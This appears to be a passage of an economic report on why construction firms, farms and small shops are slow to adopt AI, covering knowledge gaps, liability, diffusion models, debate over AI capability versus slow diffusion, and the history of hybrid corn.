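# Do gaps in practitioners' knowledge hold back AI in construction, farming and small shops?

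## The question and the three industries

Firms in construction, farming and small retail use artificial intelligence (AI) much less than firms in finance or information services. AI here covers chatbots that draft a quotation or a letter, programs that forecast sales or count the doors on a floor plan, and cameras on crop sprayers that distinguish weeds from corn. Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth must assume how fast such industries will adopt it, and the right assumption depends on what is holding them back.

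One explanation is that what practitioners and their suppliers know about AI, together with their fear of blame when it goes wrong, limits its use in these industries more than its abilities do. This would make knowledge and fear the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle whose removal would raise adoption most if the others stayed as they are. If the explanation is right, teaching roofers, growers and shopkeepers, or the people who sell to them, would raise the use of existing AI a good deal, while giving the same untaught people a more capable model would change little. If it is wrong, people who had been taught would still not use the software, because most of their working day is physical or because the saving is too small to bother with.

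The claim combines two reasons for avoiding AI, lack of knowledge and fear of the consequences, and a person can have one without the other. A builder may know exactly what an estimating program can do and avoid it because he pays for the error if it undercounts the steel. A grower may have no such fear but never have heard that a phone can help identify a leaf disease. The two reasons also overlap, since a person who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one has more reason to worry about the consequences.

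People often call these industries conservative. In this report, the word means only that their recorded uptake is low. Whether an attitude causes the low uptake is part of the question, and it would be circular to infer the attitude from the uptake and then use it to explain the uptake.

### Use, and three kinds of knowledge

Adoption is whether a firm uses a technology at all, as shown in a survey or a sales record. Intensity of use is how many of the firm's tasks, workers or hours involve it. The two can differ widely. RFD News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* reports a 2026 survey by the agency MorganMyers, in which 75 per cent of US farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT for their operations. Nearly half of those users, or a little over a third of all the farmers asked, used them at least weekly. People who agree to answer questions about AI may well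 be keener on it than other farmers, so the adoption figure is less reliable than the gap between adoption and weekly use.

The pattern is similar in farm machinery. In *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025), US dealers in seed, fertiliser and pesticide estimated that yield monitors, which record the harvest from each part of a field, were used on 66 per cent of the cropland in their area, and data analysis services of any kind on 31 per cent. Some growers study their own yield maps, but on many farms evidently nobody uses the data.

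Gaps in knowledge could hold back either adoption or intensity. The knowledge is of three kinds. Knowledge of uses is knowing which of one's own tasks the technology could help with. Skill in use is knowing how to make it work on those tasks. Judgement of output is knowing when the result is good enough to act on. The examples in the table are invented but ordinary.

| | Building firm | Farm | Shop |
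|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of uses | A roofer realises that a chatbot can search a long tender document for penalty clauses | A grower realises that software can turn spray records into the form a grain buyer wants | An owner realises that a program can suggest how much milk to order |
| Skill in use | An estimator learns to supply scaled drawings and the firm's own labour rates | A grower learns to photograph a diseased leaf close up and to state the variety and growth stage | An owner learns to correct the till's product codes before asking for a forecast |
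| Judgement of output | The estimator notices that the materials count leaves out the stairwell | The grower knows when a diagnosis justifies spraying and when to send a sample to a laboratory | The owner knows that the forecast takes no account of next week's road closure |

A software vendor can supply some of the skill by building it into the product, so that the estimator only has to upload a drawing. The ability to judge the output is harder to supply. It requires familiarity with the site, the field or the street, and much of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. It also requires feedback on whether the answer was right. How soon and how often people get that feedback depends on how an industry organises its work.

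### Small firms, counted two ways

By a simple count, most businesses in the three industries look tiny. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025), which uses US Census data for 2022, lists 3.7 million small construction businesses, of which about 79 per cent have no employees. For small retail businesses the share is 77 per cent. But solo businesses are the majority in nearly every industry. The profile's figures work out at 76 per cent for finance and 82 per cent for information, the industries that use AI most, so the share of one-person firms cannot by itself explain the difference in AI use.

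Counting workers gives a different answer. Firms with fewer than 500 employees employ 80.7 per cent of construction workers but only 34.2 per cent of retail workers, which is much closer to the shares in finance (27.5 per cent) and information (26.8 per cent). Most people who work in shops work for large chains, which can afford data teams, so the case for a knowledge gap in retail concerns small shops, not the industry as a whole.

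British figures show the same pattern. The Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025) lists 885,000 small and medium-sized firms in construction, nearly one in six of the UK's firms of that size, and 547,000 in wholesale and retail. Across all industries, three quarters of UK businesses employ nobody but their owners.

Farms need a different measure because a farm with almost no staff can work a lot of land. USDA NASS's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026) reports 1,865,000 US farms with an average size of 469 acres, though few farms are close to that average. Farms with sales under $100,000 make up 78.8 per cent of farms and operate 25.7 per cent of the land, while the 9.9 per cent with sales of $500,000 or more operate half of it. A survey that counts every farm equally therefore mostly describes small farms, whereas weighting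 by acreage shifts the emphasis to large ones. For the 48 per cent of farms that sell less than $10,000 a year, a tool that raised sales by 5 per cent would bring in at most $500, so the owner may lose very little by not knowing about it.

### Building: a new team for every job

The typical construction firm is small. About 35 per cent of US construction employees work in establishments (single places of business) with fewer than 20 people, and fewer than 10 per cent work in establishments with 500 or more, according to *Construction Employment and Payroll Spending* (2026) from NCCER, a training body for the construction trades. In house-building, nearly 80 per cent of builders and specialist trade contractors are self-employed people without a payroll, according to *Most Home Builders are Small Businesses* (2025) from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the US trade body. Among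 house-builders with paid employees, 63 per cent take in less than a million dollars a year.

These firms work together on site as subcontractors. Emrath (2020), in *Average New Home Uses 24 Different Subcontractors*, surveyed 354 builders of single-family houses and found that the average house took 24 subcontractors, who did 84 per cent of the work by cost. At least 95 per cent of builders always subcontracted the heating, the wiring and the plumbing. The median builder in the association had two construction workers on the payroll. Builders starting at least 100 houses a year subcontracted 92 per cent of the work, against 82 per cent for those starting fewer than five, so building firms do not bring the trades' know-how in-house as they grow.

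*The Construction Industry as a Loosely Coupled System* (Dubois and Gadde, 2001) examines how the organisation of construction affects learning. Dubois and Gadde observed that firms depend on each other closely during a project, because each trade must wait for the one before it, but have only weak ties once it ends, and the same team seldom works together again. Competitive tendering weakens these ties further, because a contractor who wants to compare bids needs suppliers to offer standard products and has little reason to adapt to any one supplier. They quote an older description of the house as "a pilot model for a design that never had any runs", meaning a prototype that never goes into production.

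Their argument is compatible with builders being inventive, since every site has odd problems and crews find ways round them all the time. But the crew then disperses, and the solution spreads no further than the people who were there. An electrician who works out a reliable way to check a wiring schedule with a chatbot will take the method to the next job, where the architect, the plumber and the main contractor are all new. A slow first attempt is also expensive, because a late trade delays the trades after it.

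On this account, construction firms are slow to take up new methods because of how the industry is structured, and that structure suits the work. Dubois and Gadde thought it was a sensible response to the uncertainty of building on a new site each time, and they warned that practices from other industries might not transfer. They relied mainly on one house-building project and earlier studies, two decades before chatbots, and they interpreted the industry rather than testing their explanation. Their work does show that "conservative" may describe how firms are connected rather than what their owners think.

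### Farms and shops: slow feedback and no time

Field-crop growers work the same land for decades, so they do not have the builder's problem of scattered teams, but they get feedback slowly. A corn grower in Iowa who changes the seeding plan in spring finds out in autumn whether it worked, and has perhaps forty such chances in a working life. Weather differs every year, so one good harvest after a change proves little unless part of the field stayed under the old plan for comparison.

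Dairy farmers get feedback sooner because their herds produce new figures every day. RFD News reported that AI use was strongest among dairy producers, younger farmers and larger operations. Use may be higher on dairy farms because quick feedback helps people learn a tool, or because those farms have more to gain from AI. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A shopkeeper gets faster feedback than a builder or a farmer, and can see from the till by evening whether the order was right. But nobody in a small shop has an hour to spend on the question. Small US retailers with employees have between eight and nine on average, according to figures from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which leaves little room for a technical specialist. The owner buys the stock, covers for absent staff, does the accounts and makes the decisions about software.

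In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026) describe small firms in general as planning informally and for the short term. They say the owner-manager's beliefs and sense of risk strongly influence decisions about technology, and that firms lean towards small, low-risk uses aimed at one particular problem. Their paper is a conceptual framework with no data on shops. If they are right, though, attitude and knowledge are hard to tell apart in a small shop, because the person who would have to learn the tool is also the one whose caution would rule it out.

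### How technology reaches firms of this size

Few of these firms develop technology or even search for it systematically. They get it from suppliers, so the claim being tested has to cover suppliers' knowledge as well as users'.

In building, the channel is mostly the trade in materials. Manufacturers make standard components, distributors stock them and deliver at short notice, and producers, contractors and public authorities agree on common standards. Trade bodies such as NAHB survey their members and share the findings. Dubois and Gadde noted that standard contracts hold a contractor to "current standards of workmanship", and a firm that works in an unfamiliar way may find it harder to show that it met them. For shops, the channel is the firm that supplies the till, the card reader or the accounts package. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich say that much of a small firm's AI ability lies with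 vendors, consultants, cloud platforms and public support schemes. A shop can acquire AI without the owner noticing, for example when a vendor adds a forecasting feature to software the owner already pays for.

Farmers can also learn new methods from extension services, which are publicly funded. The American one dates from the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. *The Agricultural Cooperative Extension System* (Bickell, 2024) describes its three tiers: the federal Department of Agriculture oversees it, state universities with a farming mission (the land-grant institutions) run it, and local agents do the teaching. Federal money often requires matching funds. USDA NIFA, the federal partner, describes the service's purpose as turning laboratory discoveries into tools farmers can use.

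Dealers compete with these agents to advise farmers, and they seem to do well. The National Wildlife Federation's *Where Do Farmers Get Information* (2025) summarises a 2012 survey in which Midwestern corn growers named family as the strongest influence on their decisions about farming practices, followed by chemical dealers, seed dealers and consultants. University extension ranked in the middle. Purdue University's *How U.S. Farmers Perceive Agricultural Dealers and Retailers* (2025) reports that farmers agree, at about 7 on a nine-point scale, that their relationship with the salesperson matters more than the one with the company. They also see real differences between dealers in the quality of technical advice. They still agree least with the statement that they know more than their dealer about the products they buy, although agreement rose from 4.4 in 2017 to 5.0 in 2025.

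Dealers may overrate their importance as a source of new ideas for farmers. Purdue University's *When your customers don't rank you first* found that a quarter of retailers thought dealers and their publications were the most important source for large farmers, but the farmers did not agree. Farmers put the farming press first, according to *Ag Media Leads Farmer Information Sources* (2026). The two surveys asked different things. A magazine can tell farmers about possible uses, but a decision about their own field calls for someone who has seen it. Purdue's respondents also ran unusually large farms. Its *2025 Large Commercial Producer Survey Results* covers 1,151 operations with at least $500,000 in gross income, roughly the top tenth of American farms.

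Farm dealers do more than sell products. Of the 93 field-crop dealers who gave usable replies to Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer's survey, only 4 per cent gave farmers no help with farm data. More than half stored and managed customers' yield and soil records, and 46 per cent went through the data with farmers one to one. Dealers also applied 78 per cent of the fertiliser and 51 per cent of the pesticide they sold. If a dealer buys a camera-guided sprayer, a farmer can have AI on the farm without learning anything about it, and in that case it is the dealer's knowledge that matters.

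Dealers' knowledge has gaps. In a 2024 survey by Purdue and the trade magazine CropLife, which asked about the returns on 23 precision services, many dealers did not know whether the newer ones, such as robotic soil sampling, were profitable. Most were making a profit on only five. CropLife reports that in 2026 a third of dealers were losing money on some newer systems, such as sprayers with machine vision, while 64 per cent still made money on soil sampling and variable-rate fertiliser, in which the machine changes the dose from spot to spot. Dealers therefore have a reason to promote these established services. Yet even established services can shrink. CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026) shows that the share of dealers offering variable-rate fertiliser fell from 89 per cent in 2020 to 78 per cent. The like-for-like fall is probably larger, because since 2024 the survey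 has counted only dealers who spread fertiliser for customers, which raises the percentage.

In 2026, 40 per cent of dealers expected AI to improve the advice they give on crops, and 18 per cent expected it to cut their costs. Dealers also predict their own behaviour poorly. In survey after survey, they have planned to offer far more variable-rate pesticide work in three years' time than they then did.

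## Why a useful technology spreads slowly: rival explanations and their models

Diffusion, the spread of a technology across firms over time, can be slow for at least four reasons, and economists have a model for each. Firms may not have heard of the technology. They may have worked out the cost and declined. They may want it but need years of practice to use it well. Or they may depend on dealers who earn nothing by mentioning it. All four can produce the same low uptake but call for different remedies, so a survey showing that few roofers use AI is not enough to justify a training course.

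### Spread by contact

The simplest model treats a technology like an infection, which each user passes on to others. The share of firms using it then follows the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P(t) is the share of firms that use the technology at time t, in years. K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The constant e, the base of natural logarithms, is about 2.718. The parameter a sets how far the technology has spread when t is zero, and b sets how fast it spreads after that.

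The formula assumes that the number of new users each year is b × P × (1 − P/K), where P represents existing users, who spread the news, and 1 − P/K is the fraction of eventual users who have not yet adopted. Growth is fastest halfway to the ceiling, because few people can pass on the news at the start and few remain to hear it at the end. If K is 60 per cent, a is −3 and b is 0.5, use starts at about 3 per cent and reaches 30 per cent in year six and 57 per cent in year twelve. Getting from a tenth to nine tenths of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years, or almost nine years here.

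The curve often fits well, but that does not prove that contact causes the spread. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted it to the spread of hybrid corn across the United States and found that profit explained much of the difference between regions in K and b.

The contact model is also difficult to apply to AI because people don't need to hear from a neighbour that chatbots exist. When news comes from a central source, such as television or the farming press, uptake grows fastest at the beginning and then slows, because the source reaches everyone at once. But knowledge of uses still has to travel from person to person, for example that a roofer across town searches tender documents with a chatbot. Building crews that disperse after each job would pass this on slowly, and firms that bid against each other may prefer not to share it.

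### The threshold, with a worked example

In the threshold model everyone may know about the technology, and each firm adopts when it comes out ahead:

saving − learning cost − expected liability > 0

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or defects, and expected liability is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. Firms differ mostly in size, and a firm with more work saves more from the same learning. As the learning cost falls or the saving grows, adoption becomes worthwhile for more firms. If most firms are of middling size, the number of users follows an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, even if firms pass no information to each other.

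In an invented example, a builder considers a program that counts materials from drawings. It would save him £3,000 a year, but learning it would cost him £2,400 in lost working time, and he expects its mistakes to cost him £1,000 in liability. He would lose £400, so he declines.

| Change | Saving | Learning cost | Expected liability | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £3,000 | £2,400 | £1,000 | −£400 | Decline |
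| Learning cost halves | £3,000 | £1,200 | £1,000 | +£800 | Adopt |
| Someone else bears the liability | £3,000 | £2,400 | £0 | +£600 | Adopt |
| Saving doubles | £6,000 | £2,400 | £1,000 | +£2,600 | Adopt |

Each of the three changes reverses the decision, so the builder's refusal does not identify a single bottleneck. A trainer could blame the learning cost, a lawyer the liability and a software engineer the modest saving, and all of them would be right about this builder. Calling one of these the binding constraint means comparing the effects of changing each while the others stay fixed. Doubling the saving has the largest effect in the table, but it is also the largest change in cash. Any improvement of more than £400 would be enough to reverse the decision. That is about a sixth off the learning cost, two fifths off the liability or 13 per cent on the saving. The practical question is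 which of these would cost least to achieve.

The answer also depends on how many firms are close to breaking even. A builder with a tenth of the work might save £300 a year and face £100 of liability, but he would take just as long to learn the program and so would lose £2,200. Halving his learning cost would still leave him £1,000 short, and neither of the other two changes would bring him close to breaking even. If most builders resemble him, a course that persuades the first builder to adopt the program will hardly affect the industry's adoption rate.

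All three kinds of knowledge affect the calculation. A builder who lacks knowledge of uses underestimates the saving, perhaps because he does not realise that the program can also price changes to the job. The £2,400 pays for skill in use. Judgement of output affects the liability. If the program has a 5 per cent chance of making a £20,000 mistake, the expected loss is £1,000. A builder who can spot most such mistakes might cut the chance to 2 per cent and the expected loss to £400, which would put him £200 ahead, before counting the time he spends checking.

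Better software would also change all three numbers, since it could save more time, take less learning and make fewer mistakes. That weakens the idea that a more capable model would do little for untaught users. If the improvement makes the program easier to use, it helps them in the same way a course would.

### Learning by trial

The example counts the whole learning cost against one year. If the builder kept the program for three years at the same annual figures, he would gain £3,600. He would then decline only if he were short of time now, doubted the figures, or expected his new skill to go out of date. The threshold model does not describe how that skill builds up or decays.

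Economists describe learning by doing with the target-input model. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, used it to study new seed in agriculture, and Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, applied it to a single user who chooses between technologies. On each trial, the user sets the level of some input, such as the amount of fertiliser for a field, and only afterwards finds out which level would have been best. The best level varies from trial to trial around an average that the user does not know. The loss is the square of the gap between the chosen level and the best one, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

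A user who always picks the best guess has an expected loss in two parts. One part, s, comes from the variation between trials, and no amount of practice removes it. The other comes from ignorance of the average, and after n trials it is

V(n) = V(0) / (1 + n × V(0)/s)

where V(0) is the loss from ignorance before any trial. Each trial reduces V(n), and early trials reduce it most. If conditions vary a great deal, s is large and each trial teaches less.

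In an invented example, a tool saves £1,200 per use for someone with nothing left to learn, ignorance costs a beginner £2,000 on the first use, and s is four times V(0). The first use then loses £800, the second £400 and the third £133. The fourth makes £57, and by the end of the eighth the user has recovered the early losses. That takes eight weeks for a shopkeeper who uses the tool for a weekly order, but eight years for a grower who uses it once a season, and longer if bad weather makes the results harder to read. A builder falls somewhere in between, because he may price dozens of jobs a year but finds out whether the count was right only on the ones he wins and builds.

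Other people's trials can count towards n. If four neighbours run the same trial and share honest results, the grower learns from five trials a year, makes a gain in the second year and recovers the first year's loss by the end of the third. But each of the five would rather let the others bear the first losses, so sharing can also delay the first trials.

Jovanovic and Nyarko were mainly interested in what happens when a user changes technology. Each technology has a limit to its productivity, so long-run growth requires switching to better ones. But each switch destroys some expertise, and a bigger leap destroys more. The prospect of a temporary fall in output may keep the user on the old technology for good. The expertise at stake can be large. In an earlier paper with Nyarko, Jovanovic (1995) noted that improvement on a single process had reached several hundred percentage points in some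 activities.

AI tools change every few months, which affects the builder's choice between starting now and waiting. Suppose that next year's program will cost only £1,200 to learn. If what he learns now carries over in full, starting now earns him £3,600 over three years, and waiting a year earns him £2,800. If nothing carries over and he must learn the new program from scratch, starting now earns only £2,400, so he does better to wait. How much carries over from one generation of AI to the next in these trades would have to be measured, and it may differ between a habit such as checking totals and a trick for phrasing requests.

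### What dealers gain by telling

Firms of this size get most of their technology through suppliers, so the knowledge may sit with someone who has little reason to share it. A dealer or distributor will explain a product when

chance of a sale × margin − cost of explaining − loss of other sales > 0

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program costs £500 a year, the dealer keeps a fifth of that, and one customer in four buys after a demonstration. The dealer expects to earn £25 from a demonstration that takes £80 of a salesperson's time, and so doesn't mention the program, even if it would save the customer £3,000. The customer's gain affects the dealer's calculation only through goodwill, which can matter a good deal where farmers buy from the same salesperson for years.

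A free or cheap chatbot has no margin, so dealers have no direct reason to teach it. A dealer who sells herbicide may also lose money by recommending a sprayer that uses less of it. But a firm that rents out shop tills can add a sales forecast to keep its subscribers, which gives it good reason to show shop owners how to use the forecast. The model implies that AI inside a product someone already sells should spread faster than an equally useful general-purpose chatbot, and that teaching dealers will achieve little unless they can make money from what they learn. Experiments that inform dealers can test the second prediction.

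### Know-how that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge makes it harder to separate obstacles on the user's side from those on the machine's. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. The economist David Autor applied this to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer had to write down the rules of a task before a computer could do it, so tasks whose rules nobody could state stayed with people. Autor wrote that engineers could get around this by simplifying the surroundings until fixed rules were enough, as in a factory or warehouse, or by having the machine infer the rules from examples.

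Today's AI takes the second route, so it has learned much that nobody wrote down as rules. But it depends on records, and many trades leave few of the relevant kind. A plasterer feels through the trowel when a coat is ready to finish. If AI cannot tell, a course on using AI would not help the plasterer with this task, because the limit is AI's capability, meaning what it can do on a task when someone uses it competently.

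Users may also lack tacit knowledge, such as a sense of how much to trust a materials count. People who have this sense get more from the same program than those who do not.

Some information is merely unrecorded. A shopkeeper knows that the school breaks up on Friday, and a forecasting program that has not been told will order too many sandwiches, but she could easily type it in. This makes a rough test possible, in which an experienced practitioner gives the program everything he or she can put into words, photographs or measurements. The errors that remain are a fair measure of the limit on capability, and the difference between this result and an ordinary user's is a fair measure of the gap in knowledge.

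### Slow diffusion or missing capability

Public debate about AI's slow uptake has largely been between two positions, neither specific to builders or shopkeepers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out one of them in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish four stages, which are new methods, products built on those methods, individual adoption and wider diffusion, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came about forty years after Edison's first central power station, when firms had rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

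They also warn against reading too much into adoption figures. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they stress that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep improving fast, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Narayanan writes in *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* that "the true bottlenecks lie downstream of capabilities".

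Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software, a trade with few legal barriers and rapid uptake. Their *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that people are accountable for. It cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents raised lines of code eightfold but releases by only 30 per cent. If the same holds for an estimator who spends a third of his time counting materials, an instant and perfect count would free at most a third of his time, because he still has to visit the site, set a price the client will accept and take responsibility for it. In the threshold model, this remaining work limits the saving.

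The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks these explanations excuse a technology that cannot yet do the work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he compares adopting AI with hiring a person. Firms hire all the time, although it is slow and risky because good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. An AI with the abilities of a good employee should be easier to take on, because it could read the firm's files in minutes and a firm satisfied with one copy could order an identical one. Patel argues that if AI were that good, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it. Since they were spending far less, he concludes that AI lacks the ability.

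Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. His example is a biologist who judges whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a program could easily learn this. Patel replies that it would need separate training for the way each laboratory prepares its slides, and more training for the next small task, whereas a person picks such things up from a few remarks. He had already written on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that stodgy management was not what kept large companies from rebuilding their work around AI. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that AI did a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but that he still hired people because he could not coach it to improve as he could an employee.

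The comparison with hiring is a problem for explanations that blame small firms' slow adoption of AI on users' ignorance. A builder who hires a bookkeeper does not need a course in how to use one, because the bookkeeper asks for the receipts, notices a missing invoice and learns which customers pay late. If the builder must learn how to get the same help from AI, his knowledge gap exists partly because the AI cannot make up for what he doesn't know.

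The argument is weaker for the many building firms without employees, however, because there is little evidence of how easily they would hire anyone. An employee would also do physical work, which makes up most of a roofer's day. Patel's test is whether AI can replace a worker, but a program that fails it may still be worth having if it saves £3,000 a year. Such a program could well spread slowly because firms are cautious and need time to learn how to use it, even if Patel is right about AI as a whole.

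Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a position between these two in his reply to Patel. He said that individual developers and start-ups adopted his company's coding tool many months before large enterprises did, because a large company has to involve lawyers and security staff and then persuade several layers of managers. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. He has a commercial interest in that forecast. Still, the tool's capability cannot explain why it spread at different speeds in different firms. His list of obstacles also explains little about a shop with eight staff, where the owner can start using a chatbot without asking anyone.

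Part of the dispute is over which failures count as limits of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor count safety among the causes of slow diffusion, citing a hospital program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. By the definition of capability given above, this was a failure of the program and not of the doctors. Narayanan's talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) comes closer to Patel's view. He and his colleagues tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. A program that is right 70 per cent of the time may succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, so that a firm can use it for those, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. Narayanan suggests that people who try AI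 and have little success may know something about its limits that the industry does not.

His point applies well to estimators. An estimator who cannot predict which drawings the program will miscount must check them all, and may be right to keep counting by hand.

### The case that non-users are right

Many economists reason that if a new method is profitable, some firms will notice and use it, so they suspect that it is not profitable for the firms that don't use it. Tavneet Suri's study of Kenyan maize growers attributed much of the non-use of hybrid seed to differences between farms in returns and supply costs, without assuming that the growers were making a mistake. Likewise, the average saving in a trial can overstate what other firms would save, because the firms that joined may be the ones with the most to gain.

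This explanation needs no special assumptions to apply to small firms. On a very small farm, an hour spent with a chatbot is an hour taken from something else. Waiting can also be sensible when the next version will be easier to use and today's skill may not last, as the builder's three-year calculation showed.

This explanation is weakest in assuming that firms know what they are declining. In the trial model, a user cannot learn a tool's value without using it, and the first few uses lose money. A firm that gives up after two uses has learned about its own early results but little about the tool. Declining may be reasonable given what the owner knows and still be a mistake that a demonstration would correct. Distinguishing such mistakes from well-informed refusals takes outside evidence, ideally from firms that received training or a better tool by chance.

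Some commonly quoted observations do little to distinguish between the rival explanations. An S-shaped adoption curve fits every model. A cluster of users in one district may show that neighbours teach each other, but neighbours also share soil, customers and a dealer. Owners who say in a survey that they lack skills may be giving the reason they find easiest to admit. The observations in the table are more useful because, for each one, at least one rival explanation predicts something different.

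| Observation | Explanation it supports | What a rival explanation would lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Firms chosen by lot for training still use the tool a year later, and firms without training do not | Lack of knowledge | If the saving were too small, use would fall back once the course ended |
| Trained firms drop the tool, although skilled testers find that it does the job well | Too little to gain | If knowledge were the obstacle, trained firms would keep using it |
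| Experienced practitioners supply everything they can put into words or pictures, and the results are still unusable | Missing capability | If ignorance were the obstacle, experts would get good results |
| Use jumps soon after a better model appears, with no training | Missing capability, or a model that is easier to learn | If news had to travel by contact, use would rise gradually |
| Use rises when a vendor or insurer agrees to pay for errors, and the tool stays the same | Fear of liability | If firms did not know what the tool was for, a guarantee would change little |
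| Firms use AI for letters but not for quantities, although it is equally reliable at both | Fear of liability | If skill were the obstacle, firms would avoid both |
| Among firms with similar savings, those that see results weekly take up a tool years before those that see them once a season | Learning by trial | If only the size of the saving mattered, they would adopt at about the same time |
| Firms take up a tool soon after a business contact does, and firms of the same size and district without that contact do not | Spread by contact | If firms adopted whenever the sum came out positive, the contact would make no difference |
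| Use rises when a dealer's margin rises, and the price to the customer stays the same | Dealers' incentives | If customers already knew the tool's value, the margin would not matter |

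## How earlier technologies spread on farms

The US government has tracked seed and machinery on farms for most of a century, which gives an unusually long record for comparing these explanations. The best-known case is hybrid corn. Breeders inbreed corn plants for four or more generations and then cross the lines, and in the 1930s the crossed seed yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than the open-pollinated corn that farmers already grew. But farmers could no longer save part of the harvest as seed for the following year. They had to buy seed every spring, and the price probably deterred some of them during the Depression, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016).

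### Two towns in Iowa

*Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, by the Iowa State College sociologists Ryan and Gross, traced the seed's spread from farm to farm. Gross interviewed about 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. The seed left the experimental stage in about 1927, and almost every farmer was using it a little over ten years later, although some planted it at least ten years before others.

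In a 1943 article the two men reported that about half of the farmers had first heard of the seed from a salesman and about 15 per cent from a neighbour. When Gross asked which source had influenced them most, nearly half named neighbours and about a third named salesmen. Farmers also tested the seed themselves, usually on a few acres, and took three or four years to plant all their corn land with it.

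Iowa farmers plausibly waited five or six years on average between hearing of hybrid corn seed and planting it, a long delay for seed that yielded a fifth more corn. Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* made the study famous, put the average at about nine years. Textbooks present the wait as more certain than it is, and nine years is hard to fit to the dates. Hybrids covered half of Iowa's corn acreage by about 1938, so the typical farmer had probably tried some by 1936 or 1937. A nine-year wait would mean that he had heard of the seed almost as soon as it existed.

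The farmers were recalling conversations from up to fourteen years earlier, and asking who influenced them most encourages an oversimplified answer. Both towns were in good corn country, where nearly all farmers eventually adopted the seed, so the interviews can help explain who adopted first but not why farmers in some places never did.

### Profit across the states

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, compared places instead of people. He fitted the logistic curve described earlier to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and 132 smaller crop districts. The fitted curve gave each place a ceiling, a speed and a starting date, defined as the date when hybrids reached a tenth of their ceiling.

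| State | Starting date | Years from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% |
| North Carolina | 1945 | 12.6 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

The date when hybrid corn began to spread in a region depended mostly on seed companies and on breeders at state experiment stations. Corn bred for Iowa did poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region, and Southern farmers had no good ones to buy before the mid-1940s. Griliches thought it made no sense to call those farmers slow. Companies went first to places where corn took up the most farmland. When he grouped districts by starting year, the correlation between that year and the density of corn was −0.82, or −0.94 without the Southeast.

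Researchers did the founding work on hybrid corn seed in New York and Connecticut, but sales took off in the middle of the Corn Belt. South-eastern Pennsylvania, which grew more corn than the districts around it, also started using the seed before any of them. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that the seed simply spread outwards from where it began. Company executives told Griliches that market size was one of the main things they considered.

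Once good seed was on sale, how fast hybrid corn spread depended on what farmers stood to gain. Griliches had to measure that gain indirectly, because spot checks of three sources on the extra yield from hybrids showed no relation between them. He relied mainly on the average farm's corn acreage and on an area's yield before hybrids, assuming that hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere. Together these two measures explained about two thirds of the differences in speed between states. Across districts, hybrids spread about a third faster where the acreage per farm was double, and about 50% faster where the old yield was double.

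The same two measures explained 71 per cent of the differences in ceilings between states, but only 39 per cent between districts, even after Griliches added farm capital. The ceilings also proved temporary. In 1980 the economist Robert Dixon used later figures to show that hybrids had come to cover nearly all the corn land in most states. Griliches had allowed for this, since a ceiling can rise when corn becomes more profitable to grow. He later recalled that the rising yields and falling price of hybrids were major driving forces. Some farmers who refused hybrids in 1940 were turning down a worse and more expensive product than the one they bought later.

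### The quarrel over profit and information

Griliches played down the sociologists' explanations. He thought status, education and attitudes might decide which farmer adopted first, but that such differences would "tend to cancel themselves out" across regions and over time. An index of living standards added nothing reliable to his estimates of how fast adoption spread. He also said he could redefine most sociological variables as economic ones.

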